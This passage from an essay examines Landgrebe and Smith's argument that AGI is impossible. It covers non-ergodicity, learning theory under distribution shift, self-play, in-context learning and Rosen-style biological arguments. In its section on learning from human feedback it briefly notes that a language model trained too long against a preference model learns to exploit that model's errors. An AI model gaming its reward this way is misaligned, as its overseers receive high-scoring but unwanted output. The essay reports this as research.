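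These studies support Landgrebe and Smith's view that human behaviour is non-ergodic. They are also a good reason not to treat the average person as a model of any particular person. But Molenaar still recommended modelling people, by measuring one person many times and fitting a model to that person's own data, which is also how we would study a single urn.

Another approach looks for stable quantities inside non-ergodic signals. In 2022 Madhur Mangalam and Damian Kelty-Stephen examined fluctuating series of the kind that physiologists record from the body. They found that common statistics such as the standard deviation can be non-ergodic themselves, whereas measures of a signal's fractal structure behaved ergodically. A simple measure of this type comes from looking at how the typical size *F* of the fluctuations grows with the length *s* of the stretch of signal:

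F(s) ∝ s^H.

If successive fluctuations are unrelated, H is 0.5, and if a rise tends to follow a rise, H is larger. Using H in place of the raw signal is like using the growth rate in place of wealth in Peters's gamble. The example shows that a non-ergodic biological signal can contain a regularity that mathematics captures well. However, H describes only how a signal's fluctuations relate to one another. Two people whose heartbeats had the same H might have little else in common, and we couldn't use H to predict what either of them would say next.

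## Learning a behaviour without a model of its cause

According to premise B1, emulating a system's behaviour in software requires a mathematical model of the system that predicts the behaviour. The main objection to the book is that machine learning doesn't need such a model. Engineers need examples of the behaviour or feedback on a program's performance, a function flexible enough to fit many patterns, and a procedure that keeps adjusting the function to reduce its errors. None of these describes what goes on inside the person or thing that produced the examples. If training can produce a machine that copes with the world about as well as people do, then AGI doesn't depend on anyone being able to model a brain.

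Rapaport comes close to this objection when he asks whether we might understand the visual system well enough to reproduce it on a computer without having a complete mathematical account of it. He cites the AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord's example of a cup of coffee, a complex, dynamic system that one would normally analyse with calculus. An engineer who wants to build something that behaves like it doesn't have to use calculus. The anonymous reviewer at Astral Codex Ten says more bluntly that we build things all the time without understanding them. Rapaport doesn't think training alone will produce AGI, however. He expects that engineers will have to combine trained networks with programs that remember, reason and plan.

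### Training on three restaurant bills

Suppose we want a program to tip the way a certain diner does. On bills of 10, 20 and 30 euros she left 2, 2 and 5 euros. We choose the function

f(x) = w·x,

where *x* is the bill in tens of euros, f(x) is the predicted tip and *w* is a parameter we don't know yet. As the loss for each bill we take the square of the difference between the prediction and the real tip. If we start from w = 0, the program predicts no tip at all, and its average loss is (2² + 2² + 5²)/3 = 11.

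The computer then works out how the average loss responds to a small change in *w*. For these bills the slope is (28/3)·(w − 1.5), which is −14 at the start. A negative slope means that raising *w* will lower the loss, so the computer moves *w* a little way against the slope:

w → w − 0.05 · slope.

The first step takes *w* from 0 to 0.7 and the loss from 11 to about 3.5. The second takes *w* to about 1.07 and the loss to about 1.35. After ten steps the program has learned to tip 15%, with *w* within 0.003 of 1.5 and the loss almost at its minimum of 0.5.

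Habit, guilt and billions of neurons may all have contributed to the 5 euros, but the computer used only three pairs of numbers.

### Which model B1 requires

An engineer might have a model of the diner's brain, of her tips or of the training procedure. Nobody has a model of her brain. The model of her tips is the formula f(x) = 1.5x. The engineer wrote the update rule and so knows the training procedure exactly, but in a large network this isn't enough to predict which parameters training will produce. Simon calls the usual procedure non-ergodic because runs get stuck, but engineers use it anyway and test the result.

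B1 requires a model "of this system". If the system is the brain, the tipping program is a tiny counterexample, because it roughly predicts something a brain does without modelling the brain. If a model of the tips also counts as a model of the system, B1 is true but hardly a restriction, because any program that matched the behaviour would itself be the required model. B2 would then have to mean that nobody can obtain an adequate model of people's *outputs* by any method, including training. Knowing the training procedure doesn't satisfy B1 on either reading, because the update rule predicts no tips until someone supplies the bills.

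### The authors' answer

Landgrebe and Smith answer that a trained neural network is still a mathematical model, though an implicit one. In their 2023 reply to Søgaard, they even object to the word "training", because the computer is only minimising a loss function. They describe a language model as an approximate mathematical model of the *sample corpus*, the body of text it was fitted to. This is a model of outputs, and engineers evidently made it without modelling the brains of the people who wrote the text. Landgrebe and Smith's case against learning therefore has to rest on a claim about data.

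*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* claims that human behaviour has no stable distribution for engineers to sample. Rapaport quotes a passage about conversation in which the book says "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material". Astral Codex Ten quotes a similar passage, which says that new behaviour can emerge at every stage, so the examples come from "a constantly changing, evasive distribution".

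In their 2019 paper on AGI, Landgrebe and Smith contrast conversation with road traffic. Networks can forecast traffic because it repeats in daily and weekly cycles. Conversations are erratic, they say, and vary as much as everything people have done since our species emerged. They add that a transcript leaves out how each speaker interpreted the other, which is an essential link between one remark and the next. In 2026 they make a similar argument about practical intelligence. They think it operates unconsciously, and that nobody could ever supply suitable training data for it.

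The diner's reasons are missing from our data too. Missing information limits a program's accuracy when it affects the output and can't be inferred from the recorded data. If the diner's mood adds a euro to her tip or subtracts one with equal probability, a program that sees only the bill can't predict the tip with an average squared error below 1. But it could still tip as sensibly as she does, because that doesn't require guessing her mood on a particular evening. Conversation is harder, since a good reply often depends on what the other person meant. We can only find out by trying how much of that meaning a program can infer from the words.

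The 2019 paper cited GPT-2's score of only 4.1% on a question-answering test as evidence that language models were not the answer. The following year OpenAI tried GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters, on questions from the same set. It got about 30% right when the prompt included some example questions with their answers. That was still a poor score, but OpenAI had improved it without a better model of the brain.

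### Empirical risk and true risk

Landgrebe and Smith set out their case against learning formally in 2026. They call the average loss on the training examples, which training tries to reduce, the *empirical risk*. It serves as an estimate of the *true risk*,

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D,

which is the expected loss on a new example from the distribution D.

The two can differ greatly. The curve f(x) = 1.5x² − 4.5x + 5 passes through all three of our diner's tips, so its empirical risk is zero. For a bill of 100 euros, it predicts a tip of 110 euros.

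Engineers guard against this by testing the program on examples that they kept out of training. If each loss lies between 0 and 1 and the *n* test examples are independent draws from D, then with 95% probability the average test loss is within

√(ln 40 / 2n)

of the true risk. With 10,000 test examples, that is about 1.4 percentage points. The guarantee holds whatever D is, as long as the program later meets examples from the same D.

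Landgrebe and Smith deny that this last condition can be met for human behaviour. They write D₀ for the training distribution and D₁ for the distribution in use, and state their own condition as

D₁ ∪ D₀ ≠ D₀.

They say that if this condition holds, even a very small empirical risk guarantees nothing about future performance, and that it always holds for human intelligence. The notation is odd, because ∪ joins sets and a distribution is more than a set. If we read the condition as a statement about sets of possible examples, it means that the program will meet an example that could not have appeared in training. But the surrounding text sets only the weaker condition that D₁ and D₀ differ. If spam rises from a fifth of all email to four fifths, the distribution has changed even though no new kind of email has appeared.

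Neither condition follows from the fact that people keep producing new things. Almost every email differs from all earlier ones, yet a spam filter can process new emails for years without their distribution changing much.

A program without the formal guarantee may fail or may work well. Our 15% rule would be wrong at almost every meal in Tokyo, where people don't normally tip, but it would do fairly well in Toronto, where tips of 15% or more are common. The guarantee is missing in both cities, so we can't use its absence to predict where the rule will fail.

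### Non-ergodicity without shift, and shift without non-ergodicity

Landgrebe and Smith derive their condition from non-ergodicity, but the two are independent. Wealth in Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet a program that learns the odds from the first thousand rounds will face the same odds in the next thousand.

A program trained on data from an ergodic system can still fail on new inputs. The chaotic rule that replaces *x* with 4*x*(1 − *x*) is ergodic, but suppose we train a program only on values of *x* below 0.25. In that range the output rises steadily from 0 to 0.75, and the line *y* = 3*x* fits tolerably well. At *x* = 0.9, however, the line gives 2.7, when the correct value is 0.36. The new input falls outside the training range because of how we chose the training data.

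Non-ergodicity does cause a shift when we train a program on one history and apply it to another. A program trained on a single Pólya's urn whose share of red settled at 80% will do badly with an urn that settled at 30%. A program that has learned one person's habits may be useless for predicting another's. We can avoid this problem by training the program on many urns and showing it the earlier draws from each new one.

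### What a network can represent

Defenders of neural networks often appeal to the *universal approximation theorem*, which George Cybenko proved in one form in 1989, as did Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White. It concerns networks with a single hidden layer,

g(x) = C · σ(A·x + b),

where A, *b* and C contain the adjustable parameters and σ is a fixed function that the network applies to each number in A·x + b. In the version that Landgrebe and Smith give, σ is any continuous function that isn't a polynomial. For every continuous function *f* on a closed and bounded set, and every error ε > 0, some network of this kind stays within ε of *f* everywhere on the set.

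We can see why by building such a network by hand. Let σ(z) be *z* when *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

σ(x) − 2σ(x − 1) + σ(x − 2)

is a tent that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, falls back to 0 at x = 2 and is 0 everywhere else. By adding up tents of different heights and widths, we can draw any curve made of straight pieces, and with enough pieces we can follow any continuous curve as closely as we like. Ten equal pieces between 0 and 1 are enough to follow x² to within 0.0025.

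Landgrebe and Smith point out three limits of the theorem. The first is that it shows only that good parameters exist, not that training on finite data will find them. They are right, and even parameters that fit the training data may fail on new data. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave 50,000 small pictures random labels from ten categories and trained standard networks on them. The networks learned the labels perfectly but did no better than chance on new pictures, because the labels had nothing to do with what the pictures showed. The theorem doesn't show whether training will find parameters that also work on new data, which depends on the task.

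The theorem also covers only a fixed function on a bounded domain, whereas the domains of complex systems are open and shifting. An approximation that is good within its domain can be badly wrong outside it. If the last piece of our ten-piece curve continues in a straight line beyond x = 1, it gives 18.1 at x = 10, where x² is 100. A machine's possible inputs do form a bounded set, because a camera has a limited number of pixels and a prompt has a maximum length. But the training examples may cover only a small part of that set, and the theorem doesn't determine how a network trained on that part will behave on the rest.

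Landgrebe and Smith also object that the theorem presupposes a stable function to approximate, which they think non-ergodicity calls into question. Pólya's urn is a counterexample. If *s* is the share of red among the N draws so far and *r* is 1/N, the chance that the next draw is red is

(r + s) / (2r + 1).

This is a fixed, continuous function of two numbers between 0 and 1, so the theorem applies to it, even though the urn is non-ergodic. A network needs the relevant history as part of its input.

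Landgrebe and Smith accept that the theorem removes one possible obstacle, that networks might be unable to *represent* a function. But they are confident that learning systems cannot acquire models that stay reliable under sustained distribution shift.

### Learning when the distribution changes

Mathematicians have studied this question for decades, and some of their results are positive. The simplest applies to any loss between 0 and 1:

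R₁(f) ≤ R₀(f) + d(D₀, D₁).

Here R₀ and R₁ are the true risks before and after the shift, and *d* is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that D₀ and D₁ give to any one event. If a spam filter gets 2% of emails wrong before the shift and no event's probability changes by more than 5 percentage points, the filter will get at most 7% wrong after it.

In 2010 Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a more refined bound. It counts only the differences between D₀ and D₁ that matter to the family of functions under consideration, and adds a term for the lowest combined error that any single function in the family could achieve on the two distributions. If people have changed their minds about what counts as spam, that term is large, and the old examples are a poor guide however many we have. Both bounds are of limited practical use because engineers often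 can't measure the shift before it happens, and if the shift is large enough, the bounds allow any amount of error.

A learner can also keep up with gradual change by forgetting. Suppose the distribution moves by at most Δ after each example, and the learner uses only its latest *m* examples. Apart from constants, its extra error is about

1/√m + m·Δ,

because a short memory leaves too few examples and a long one contains outdated examples. If Δ is 0.0001, the best memory is about 290 examples and the extra error is about 9 percentage points. Peter Bartlett and others have analysed this kind of drift since the early 1990s. The error doesn't shrink to zero, but it doesn't grow as the drift goes on either, even if the distribution ends up nowhere near where it began. So learning can stay reliable under sustained shift, to a limited degree, when the shift is slow enough.

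*Online learning* goes further and assumes no distribution at all. Imagine a program that takes advice from N forecasters over T rounds. It starts by trusting them equally. After each round it reduces its trust in each forecaster according to how wrong that forecaster was, and in the next round it picks one at random in proportion to its trust. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, and the program reduces its trust at a suitable rate, its expected total loss exceeds that of the best forecaster by at most

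√(T · ln N / 2).

This excess, called the *regret*, is at most 186 with 1,000 forecasters and 10,000 rounds, or less than 2% of the rounds. The bound holds for every possible sequence of events, including one that an enemy wrote beforehand to fool the program. In 1998, Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth extended such bounds to the case where the best forecaster keeps changing. Their bound grows with the number of changes.

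Low regret doesn't ensure good performance. If all 1,000 forecasters predict badly, the program will too. The program also needs the right answer after each round, and in medicine or politics that can take years to arrive.

In work first released in 2017, Steve Hanneke asked which processes allow learning at all. In his setting each situation has a fixed right answer, but the situations can arrive in any random order, ergodic or not. The learner guesses each answer and is then told the right one. Hanneke showed that no learner can bring its long-run error rate to zero for *every* possible set of right answers unless new kinds of situation become rare. More exactly, however we sort all possible situations into a list of kinds, the number of kinds that have turned up must grow more slowly than the number of situations that have arrived. In 2022 Moïse Blanchard proved that this condition is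 also sufficient, and that a single learner succeeds whenever it holds.

Hoppe's urn meets the condition even though new colours never stop appearing. Its simplest version produces, on average, about 7.5 colours after 1,000 draws and only 14.4 after a million. If each whole conversation counts as a situation, conversations don't meet the condition, because nearly every long conversation is new. This gives some mathematical support to Landgrebe and Smith's remarks about endless variety. But the theorem then rules out only a learner that could master every conceivable way of matching replies to conversations, including those nobody could converse under because moving a comma changes the right reply at random. Real conversations are learnable to the extent that similar remarks call for similar replies.

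Ergodicity isn't enough for learning, either. Andrew Nobel proved in 1999 that no classification method comes arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy on every stationary ergodic process, however much data it gets. David Bailey in 1976 and Boris Ryabko in 1988 had found a similar limit for sequences of 0s and 1s. No procedure can estimate the probability of the next digit with an error that shrinks to zero for every stationary ergodic sequence, although some procedures make the *average* error over time shrink to zero. Birkhoff's theorem doesn't limit how long an ergodic process's averages take to settle, so the process can behave misleadingly for an arbitrarily long time before they do, then do so again on a longer scale. Together, Hoppe's urn and Nobel's theorem show that ergodicity is a poor test of whether a machine can learn a process.

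### Learning from feedback and self-play

A program can also learn without examples of the right behaviour if something scores its attempts. In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith argued that this works only where the machine can score the attempts automatically, as in games or in clearing debris, and that nobody can define a meaningful reward for conversation. They mention XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot whose developers measured success by the number of turns in a conversation, and doubt that this would impress anyone.

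Engineers had already found a way to avoid defining a reward by hand. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which are hard to describe in a formula. They showed a person pairs of short clips and asked which looked more like a backflip. A network learned to predict the person's choices, and its predictions served as the robot's reward. The robot learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour.

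OpenAI applied the same method to language models in 2022. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The network that predicts people's choices is only an approximation, and a program that trains against it for too long learns to exploit its mistakes, a drawback that Landgrebe and Smith would recognise.

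In *self-play* a program gets its feedback from games against itself, as AlphaGo did after learning from examples that its engineers supplied. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, given only the rules of Go and no examples. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Landgrebe and Smith conceded in 2019 that reinforcement learning lets machines create novel algorithms, and called this an exception to Ada Lovelace's principle that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

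Self-play can leave a program with weaknesses, even in Go. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, mostly by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, yet amateurs could beat the attacking program. KataGo had played millions of games against itself without learning to defend such positions, because they rarely arose in those games.

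Self-play also can't teach a program human conventions. Anton Bakhtin and colleagues found this in 2021 with Diplomacy, a board game of alliances. Their self-taught program played better than humans in a two-player version, but in the full seven-player game it developed a style that didn't fit with programs trained on human games. A year later the same group at Meta built Cicero, which combined self-play with records of human games and messages. It negotiated in English with people in an online league and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. This is more than the 2019 paper would lead us to expect, though the conversations were about a game with fixed rules and a clear winner.

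*Absolute Zero*, a 2025 project by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, applied self-play to reasoning. A language model invented small programming puzzles, tried to solve them and learned from the results, while a Python interpreter checked the answers. On tests of coding and mathematics, the model did better on average than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. But it had already been trained on human text, and it depended on the interpreter, a kind of checker that few everyday problems have.

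### Adapting within a prompt

A trained language model can learn a new pattern from its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. In 2022 Shivam Garg and colleagues trained a small network on prompts, each containing examples of a different, randomly chosen linear rule with 20 inputs. When they then gave it examples of a new rule, it predicted further values almost as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method for such problems.

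This kind of adaptation can deal with some non-ergodic processes. If someone takes one coin from a sack of coins with different biases and tosses it repeatedly, the long-run share of heads depends on which coin they took, just as each Pólya's urn has its own long-run share of red. In 2020 Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks on many sequences of this type, then tested them on new ones. The networks' predictions were nearly indistinguishable from the optimal ones. The researchers knew the optimal formula, but the networks had to learn their own version from the sequences.

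One example involves Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a prompt containing a grammar of about 500 pages, a word list and about 400 translated sentences. The model then translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines won't cope with sequences absent from their training material, and most Kalamang sentences must have been absent from Gemini's.

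Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all the benefit of such a grammar book comes from its translated example sentences rather than its explanations of the grammar. In 2023, Steve Yadlowsky and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a more general limit. Their networks adapted almost perfectly when a prompt came from one of the families of functions used in training, but failed on functions outside those families, including simple combinations of functions from the training families.

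## Arguments from biology that organisms cannot be computed

Some theoretical biologists have reached conclusions much like B2 without relying on chaos or a shortage of training data. Robert Rosen argued that organisms make their own working parts in a way that no complete computable model can capture. Others argue that evolution keeps creating possibilities that nobody could have listed beforehand, and have applied this idea to AI. Either argument, if sound, would independently support Landgrebe and Smith's claim that nobody can build a predictive model of a complex system.

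### Rosen's metabolism-repair systems

Rosen worked in relational biology, which studies how an organism's parts depend on one another and ignores their chemistry. His *metabolism-repair systems*, or (M,R)-systems, date from the 1950s and begin with a map for the organism's metabolism,

f : A → B,

where A is the set of possible nutrients and B the set of possible products. The map *f* stands for the enzymes that turn one into the other. Enzymes break down, so the organism has to keep rebuilding *f* from its own products. A repair map does this:

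Φ : B → H(A, B).

Here H(A, B) is the set of metabolisms available to the organism. Whatever carries out Φ also breaks down, and rebuilding it takes another map,

β : H(A, B) → H(B, H(A, B)),

which takes the metabolism as its input and returns the repair map. Rosen called this replication, though it doesn't refer to copying DNA or having offspring.

If a fourth map rebuilt β, a fifth would have to rebuild the fourth, and so on forever. Rosen avoided this regress by letting something the metabolism already makes serve as β. Suppose the current metabolism *f* produces *b*, and the repair map Φ turns *b* into *f*, so that Φ(b) = f. If only one of the available repair maps could turn *b* into *f*, then *b* and *f* together determine Φ. The product *b* can therefore serve as β, and the organism needs no further map.

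We can build a tiny system of this type from the digits 0 to 9, keeping only the last digit of each sum. Each possible metabolism adds a fixed digit to the nutrient, which is the only thing that comes from outside. If the nutrient is 3 and the metabolism adds 4, the product is 7. Each possible repair map adds a fixed digit to the product to get the new metabolism's digit. If the repair map adds 7, it gives 7 + 7 = 14, which becomes 4, the original metabolism's digit. Subtracting the product from this digit rebuilds the repair map: 4 − 7 = −3, and adding 10 gives 7.

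We could identify the repair map from one result only because we had allowed just ten maps. There are 10^10 conceivable ways to assign one of ten metabolisms to each of ten products, and a billion of them assign the right metabolism to the product 7. *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life* (Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues, 2010) says that many people have misunderstood Rosen's logic for closing the loop.

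Rosen called the result *closure to efficient causation*. In Aristotle's terms, the clay is the material cause of a pot and the potter is its efficient cause. In *The essence of life revisited*, Cornish-Bowden and Cárdenas (2021) explain closure as the requirement that an organism produce all its own specific catalysts, although it takes in its material from outside. A car factory doesn't meet this requirement, because its robots and tools come from other factories. Cárdenas and colleagues regard the requirement as uncontroversial, but what Rosen inferred from it is disputed.

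### Whether closure rules out computation

In *Life Itself* (1991), Rosen defined a *mechanism* as a system whose every model can run on a Turing machine. He argued that every mechanism has a largest model, which includes all its other models and can be assembled from models of the mechanism's parts. He also argued that a mechanism can't contain a closed loop of efficient causes, because some of its causes must lie outside it. Since an organism does contain such a loop, Rosen concluded that it is not a mechanism, and so has at least one model that no Turing machine can run.

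Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, stress that Rosen allowed for computer models of many, perhaps most, of an organism's behaviours. They compare his result to the incompleteness theorem, in which Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved. We can add a missing truth as a new axiom, but the enlarged system will then miss others. On their reading, we can likewise extend a model of an organism to cover any behaviour it leaves out, but we can never finish. An AGI needs only a good enough model, not a complete one, so Rosen's theorem wouldn't rule out AGI even if his proof were correct. Landgrebe and Smith also could not easily adopt the theorem, because they don't claim that a complex system's dynamics would be uncomputable if we knew them.

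Several mathematicians and computer scientists think the proof is wrong. In 2002 Christopher Landauer and Kirstie Bellman found errors in its mathematics. In 2006 Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho argued that some of Rosen's central concepts were ill-defined and that his main proof failed. Aloisius Louie, a former student of Rosen's, replied the following year that Chu and Ho had used the wrong definition of a mechanism. Louie maintains that a living system must have non-computable models. His case depends largely on the loop being *impredicative*, meaning that we can define each member only by reference to the whole that contains it.

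Programmers deal with definitions like this routinely, however. In the λ-calculus, which Church invented in the 1930s and which computes the same functions as a Turing machine, a function can take any function as its input, including itself. Suppose we want something that satisfies X = F(X), for some given F. We define

W(x) = F(x(x)).

Substituting W for *x* gives W(W) = F(W(W)), so X = W(W) satisfies X = F(X). The definition of W mentions only F, so it is not circular. The same method yields groups of functions that refer to one another. In *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009) wrote Rosen's closure as an expression in this calculus. In another version of the paper, *An expression of closure to efficient causation in terms of lambda-calculus*, they conclude that nothing in principle prevents a computer from simulating closure, and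 then ask whether closure captures everything important about life.

In *Simulating a Model of Metabolic Closure*, Cornish-Bowden, Piedrafita Fernández and colleagues did simulate a simple (M,R)-system on a computer. In 2010 the same group reported simulating a system of three interlocking chemical cycles that makes all its own catalysts, which steadily decay. If the system starts with enough of one catalyst, it produces the others and settles into a steady state. It recovers if it then loses one catalyst completely. If it starts with too little catalyst, all the reactions stop.

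Rosen's defenders can reply that this only simulates closure, because the simulated catalysts don't make anything and the real efficient cause is the computer. That is a good reason to deny that the program is alive. But B2 is about whether we can predict a system's behaviour, and simulated catalysts don't need to make real molecules for that.

In *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, Korbak (2023) objects that Rosen's argument treats living systems as if they didn't change over time and their material made no difference. He offers a version of (M,R)-systems that includes time and argues that Rosen's conclusion doesn't hold for it. Time might matter because earlier enzymes make later ones, so the circle becomes a sequence that a computer can follow one step at a time. López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson (2024) also add time to an extension of Rosen's systems by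 the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr, to study how life began.

### Possibilities that nobody can list

To predict a system's motion, physicists normally choose the phase space first, then write equations for how the state moves through it. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, argue that nobody can do this for evolution, because evolution keeps adding variables to the phase space and we can't state them in advance.

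Longo and colleagues' main example is the swim bladder, a sac of gas that lets a fish float at a chosen depth. They trace it to the lungs of early fish. Water entered some of these lungs, and the resulting sac of air and water evolved into an organ for controlling buoyancy. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or bacterium could evolve to live only inside them. Natural selection had not favored the swim bladder for housing such organisms, yet the bladder made them possible, a relation that Longo and colleagues call *enablement*. They also cite jaw bones that became bones of the middle ear, and bacterial flagella (the tails bacteria swim with), which evolved partly from proteins that had other functions.

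Longo and colleagues then ask whether we could name every such change of function that might occur in humans over the next three million years. They think we clearly couldn't, since we can't name all the environments people might live in or all the features that might prove useful there. Without a list of the variables, we can't write the equations of motion. We also don't know the future niches, which would supply the boundary conditions, so we couldn't solve the equations even if we had them.

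Longo and colleagues also cite non-ergodicity, but they rely on it less than Landgrebe and Smith do. There are 20^200, or about 10^260, possible proteins of 200 amino acids. If each of the universe's roughly 10^80 particles had made a new one every 5 × 10^(−44) seconds since the Big Bang, they would have made only about 10^141. Which proteins exist therefore depends on history. But Longo and colleagues point out that glass is non-ergodic too. It can end up in many different states, depending on how it cools, and physicists can still describe all of them in one stable phase space. They also see no problem when the number of particles in a gas varies, because physicists know what any extra particles will be like. On their account, only new *kinds* of variable cause a problem.

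A critic could answer that a swim bladder adds no new kinds of variable at the level of atoms, just as a child's learning to play tag adds none. Longo and colleagues reply that scientists invent phase spaces to make particular phenomena intelligible, and that a list of atomic positions leaves out the functions on which selection acts. They have a point about biological explanation, since nobody would explain swim bladders by listing atoms. But a simulation doesn't need a variable called "buoyancy". If we could simulate ancient fish and their surroundings in enough physical detail, swim bladders might appear even if the programmers hadn't thought of them. The computation would be hopelessly large, and random mutations would make its history differ from the real one, but neither difficulty comes from being unable to list organs in advance.

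Their argument is also narrower than B2. Longo and colleagues explicitly allow for a complete physical account of an organ, such as a heart, once it has evolved. Their claim is about where evolution will go next. An AGI would have to match people who already exist, not predict what their descendants will be like. Landgrebe and Smith apply the idea of new variables to a single brain as it learns, but they need separate evidence for that.

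### New uses for an engine block

Roli and colleagues, who include Kauffman, make the connection to AI themselves. They start from *affordances*, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment offers an agent, such as the way up that a step offers. A car's engine block can also serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight or something to crack coconuts on. Roli and colleagues claim that nobody can list all its possible uses in advance or deduce one use from another. A program works by deduction from the objects and properties that its designers defined, which Roli and colleagues call its *ontology*. They conclude that organisms can find truly new uses for things but programs can't, and that AGI is therefore impossible on any computer equivalent to a Turing machine.

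The main problem with this argument is that being unable to list every use of an object doesn't imply being unable to find a new one. Gödel's theorem, which Roli and colleagues use as a comparison, illustrates the difference. No program can list all the truths of arithmetic without also listing falsehoods, but programs can still prove theorems that nobody had proved before. People can't list every possible use of an engine block either, and Roli and colleagues don't conclude that people can't find new ones.

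The uses may be listable in the mathematical sense. If we can describe a use in writing, a simple program that prints every possible string of letters, shortest first, will eventually print the description. Almost everything it prints will be gibberish, so this is a useless way to discover anything. The hard part is recognising a good idea, so a program that looks for uses needs some way to test them.

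Their claim about ontologies is more important. It fits their example, a planning program that applies rules to named objects. Such a program can work out that an engine block will open a coconut only if someone has entered the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. A robot with a camera and motors depends less on such rules. Its designers define the pixel values and motor commands, but even if they never thought of coconuts, the robot can record what happens when one hits a corner.

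Roli and colleagues accept that a robot moving at random might strike the block or tip it onto a nut. But they object that the robot couldn't tell which earlier moves had brought it closer to success, so getting there would be "blind luck over some unknown time scale". Experiments can test this claim about how long the search takes.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested something close to it with a simulated robot in a maze full of dead ends. When they rewarded controllers for ending up close to the exit, evolution found a way out in only 3 of 40 runs, because the robots got stuck in dead ends near it. When they instead rewarded controllers for ending up somewhere new, with no measure of progress towards the exit, evolution succeeded in 39 of 40. But the maze was small, and Lehman and Stanley had chosen what would count as new.

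In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported that an evolutionary program had found a new use for a physical part. The program was meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, and they tested each design on real transistors. Some of the highest-scoring circuits were radios instead, which used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers. Bird and Layzell hadn't included aerials in the program or intended the tracks to serve as one. The program had no concept of radio, and evolved the radios by changing its designs and measuring the results.

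Roli and colleagues could reply that Bird and Layzell still chose the goal. They say that designers always supply a learning program's measure of success, and that a machine without goals of its own has no affordances. But this objection is separate from the one about finding new uses, and a machine can pursue a goal that someone gave it, such as cracking coconuts.

Roli and colleagues also say that a program's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, whereas an organism's actions come partly from the history of its internal organisation. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* replies that this history sounds like memory, which a language model has in its trained parameters and in the text of the current conversation. This answers the objection as worded, but Roli and colleagues mean something more by organisation, since an organism's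 history has built and maintained the body that acts.

### Jaeger on machines and agency

Jaeger (2023) develops this part of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. He holds that an organism has its own goals because it is *autopoietic*, meaning that it manufactures itself. A cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats, but the proteins work only if they fold properly, which requires the right conditions inside the cell. The cell maintains those conditions by using some of the same proteins and fats to control what passes through its membrane. A bacterium that swims towards food is helping to keep this process going, and nobody had to give it that goal.

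Jaeger also contrasts cells with computers. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one machine can run many programs. In a cell, the enzymes that read the genes are products of those genes, so the "software" helps to build the hardware that reads it. He also distinguishes the *large world* of organisms, where information is scarce and problems are poorly defined, from the *small world* of an algorithm, where all data has a definite format. In a 2024 paper with John Vervaeke and others, he argued that an organism has to pick out what is relevant before it has a problem that any algorithm could solve, and that this selection cannot itself be computation.

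Jaeger concedes that computers can simulate self-producing systems, for example with cellular automata (grids of cells like the Game of Life) or programs that can rewrite their own rules. He calls such simulations incomplete, citing Rosen and Louie, so this part of his case depends on their disputed mathematics. He describes true AGI as "extremely unlikely" rather than impossible, and expects that if anyone ever creates it, it will come from a biological laboratory.

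His account of why living things have goals is plausible, and it identifies a real difference between a bacterium and a chatbot. But he counts setting one's own goals as part of general intelligence, whereas a machine could meet Landgrebe and Smith's definition by coping with problems that people give it. He also accepts that algorithms may outdo people at particular tasks. The large world is a more serious obstacle, since a machine that copes as well as people do must handle vague requests and missing information. But we can't infer from the fixed format of its inputs how well it will do this. A letter written in a fixed alphabet can be ambiguous, and its reader can often still work out what the writer meant.

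### Artefacts that evolve

In *What is a machine?*, a contribution to the 2024 symposium on the book, Schulz and Hastings mostly agree with Landgrebe and Smith about digital computers, but do not think this rules out every form of AGI. They imagine an ancient civilisation of inorganic beings whose engineers build the first bacteria. Some of the bacteria drift to Earth in frozen matter and eventually evolve into us. Schulz and Hastings consider the story very improbable, but it contains no contradiction, and if it were true, intelligent beings would have descended from artefacts.

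They therefore define a machine as an artefact, or something that has evolved from one, that has specialised parts and a purpose. An *evolutionary machine* is the offspring of a line of machines that replicated, mutated and survived in some environment. By this definition, the people in their story are machines. They also mention engineers who want to send self-replicating machines into space and regard evolution in such machines as a danger to prevent.

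Landgrebe and Smith's book already had a section on machine evolution. In their 2024 reply, they call the thought experiment close to science fiction and deny that anyone can create artefacts able to evolve. They again argue that engineers build every machine from a model with a constant phase space, and that evolving systems don't have a constant phase space.

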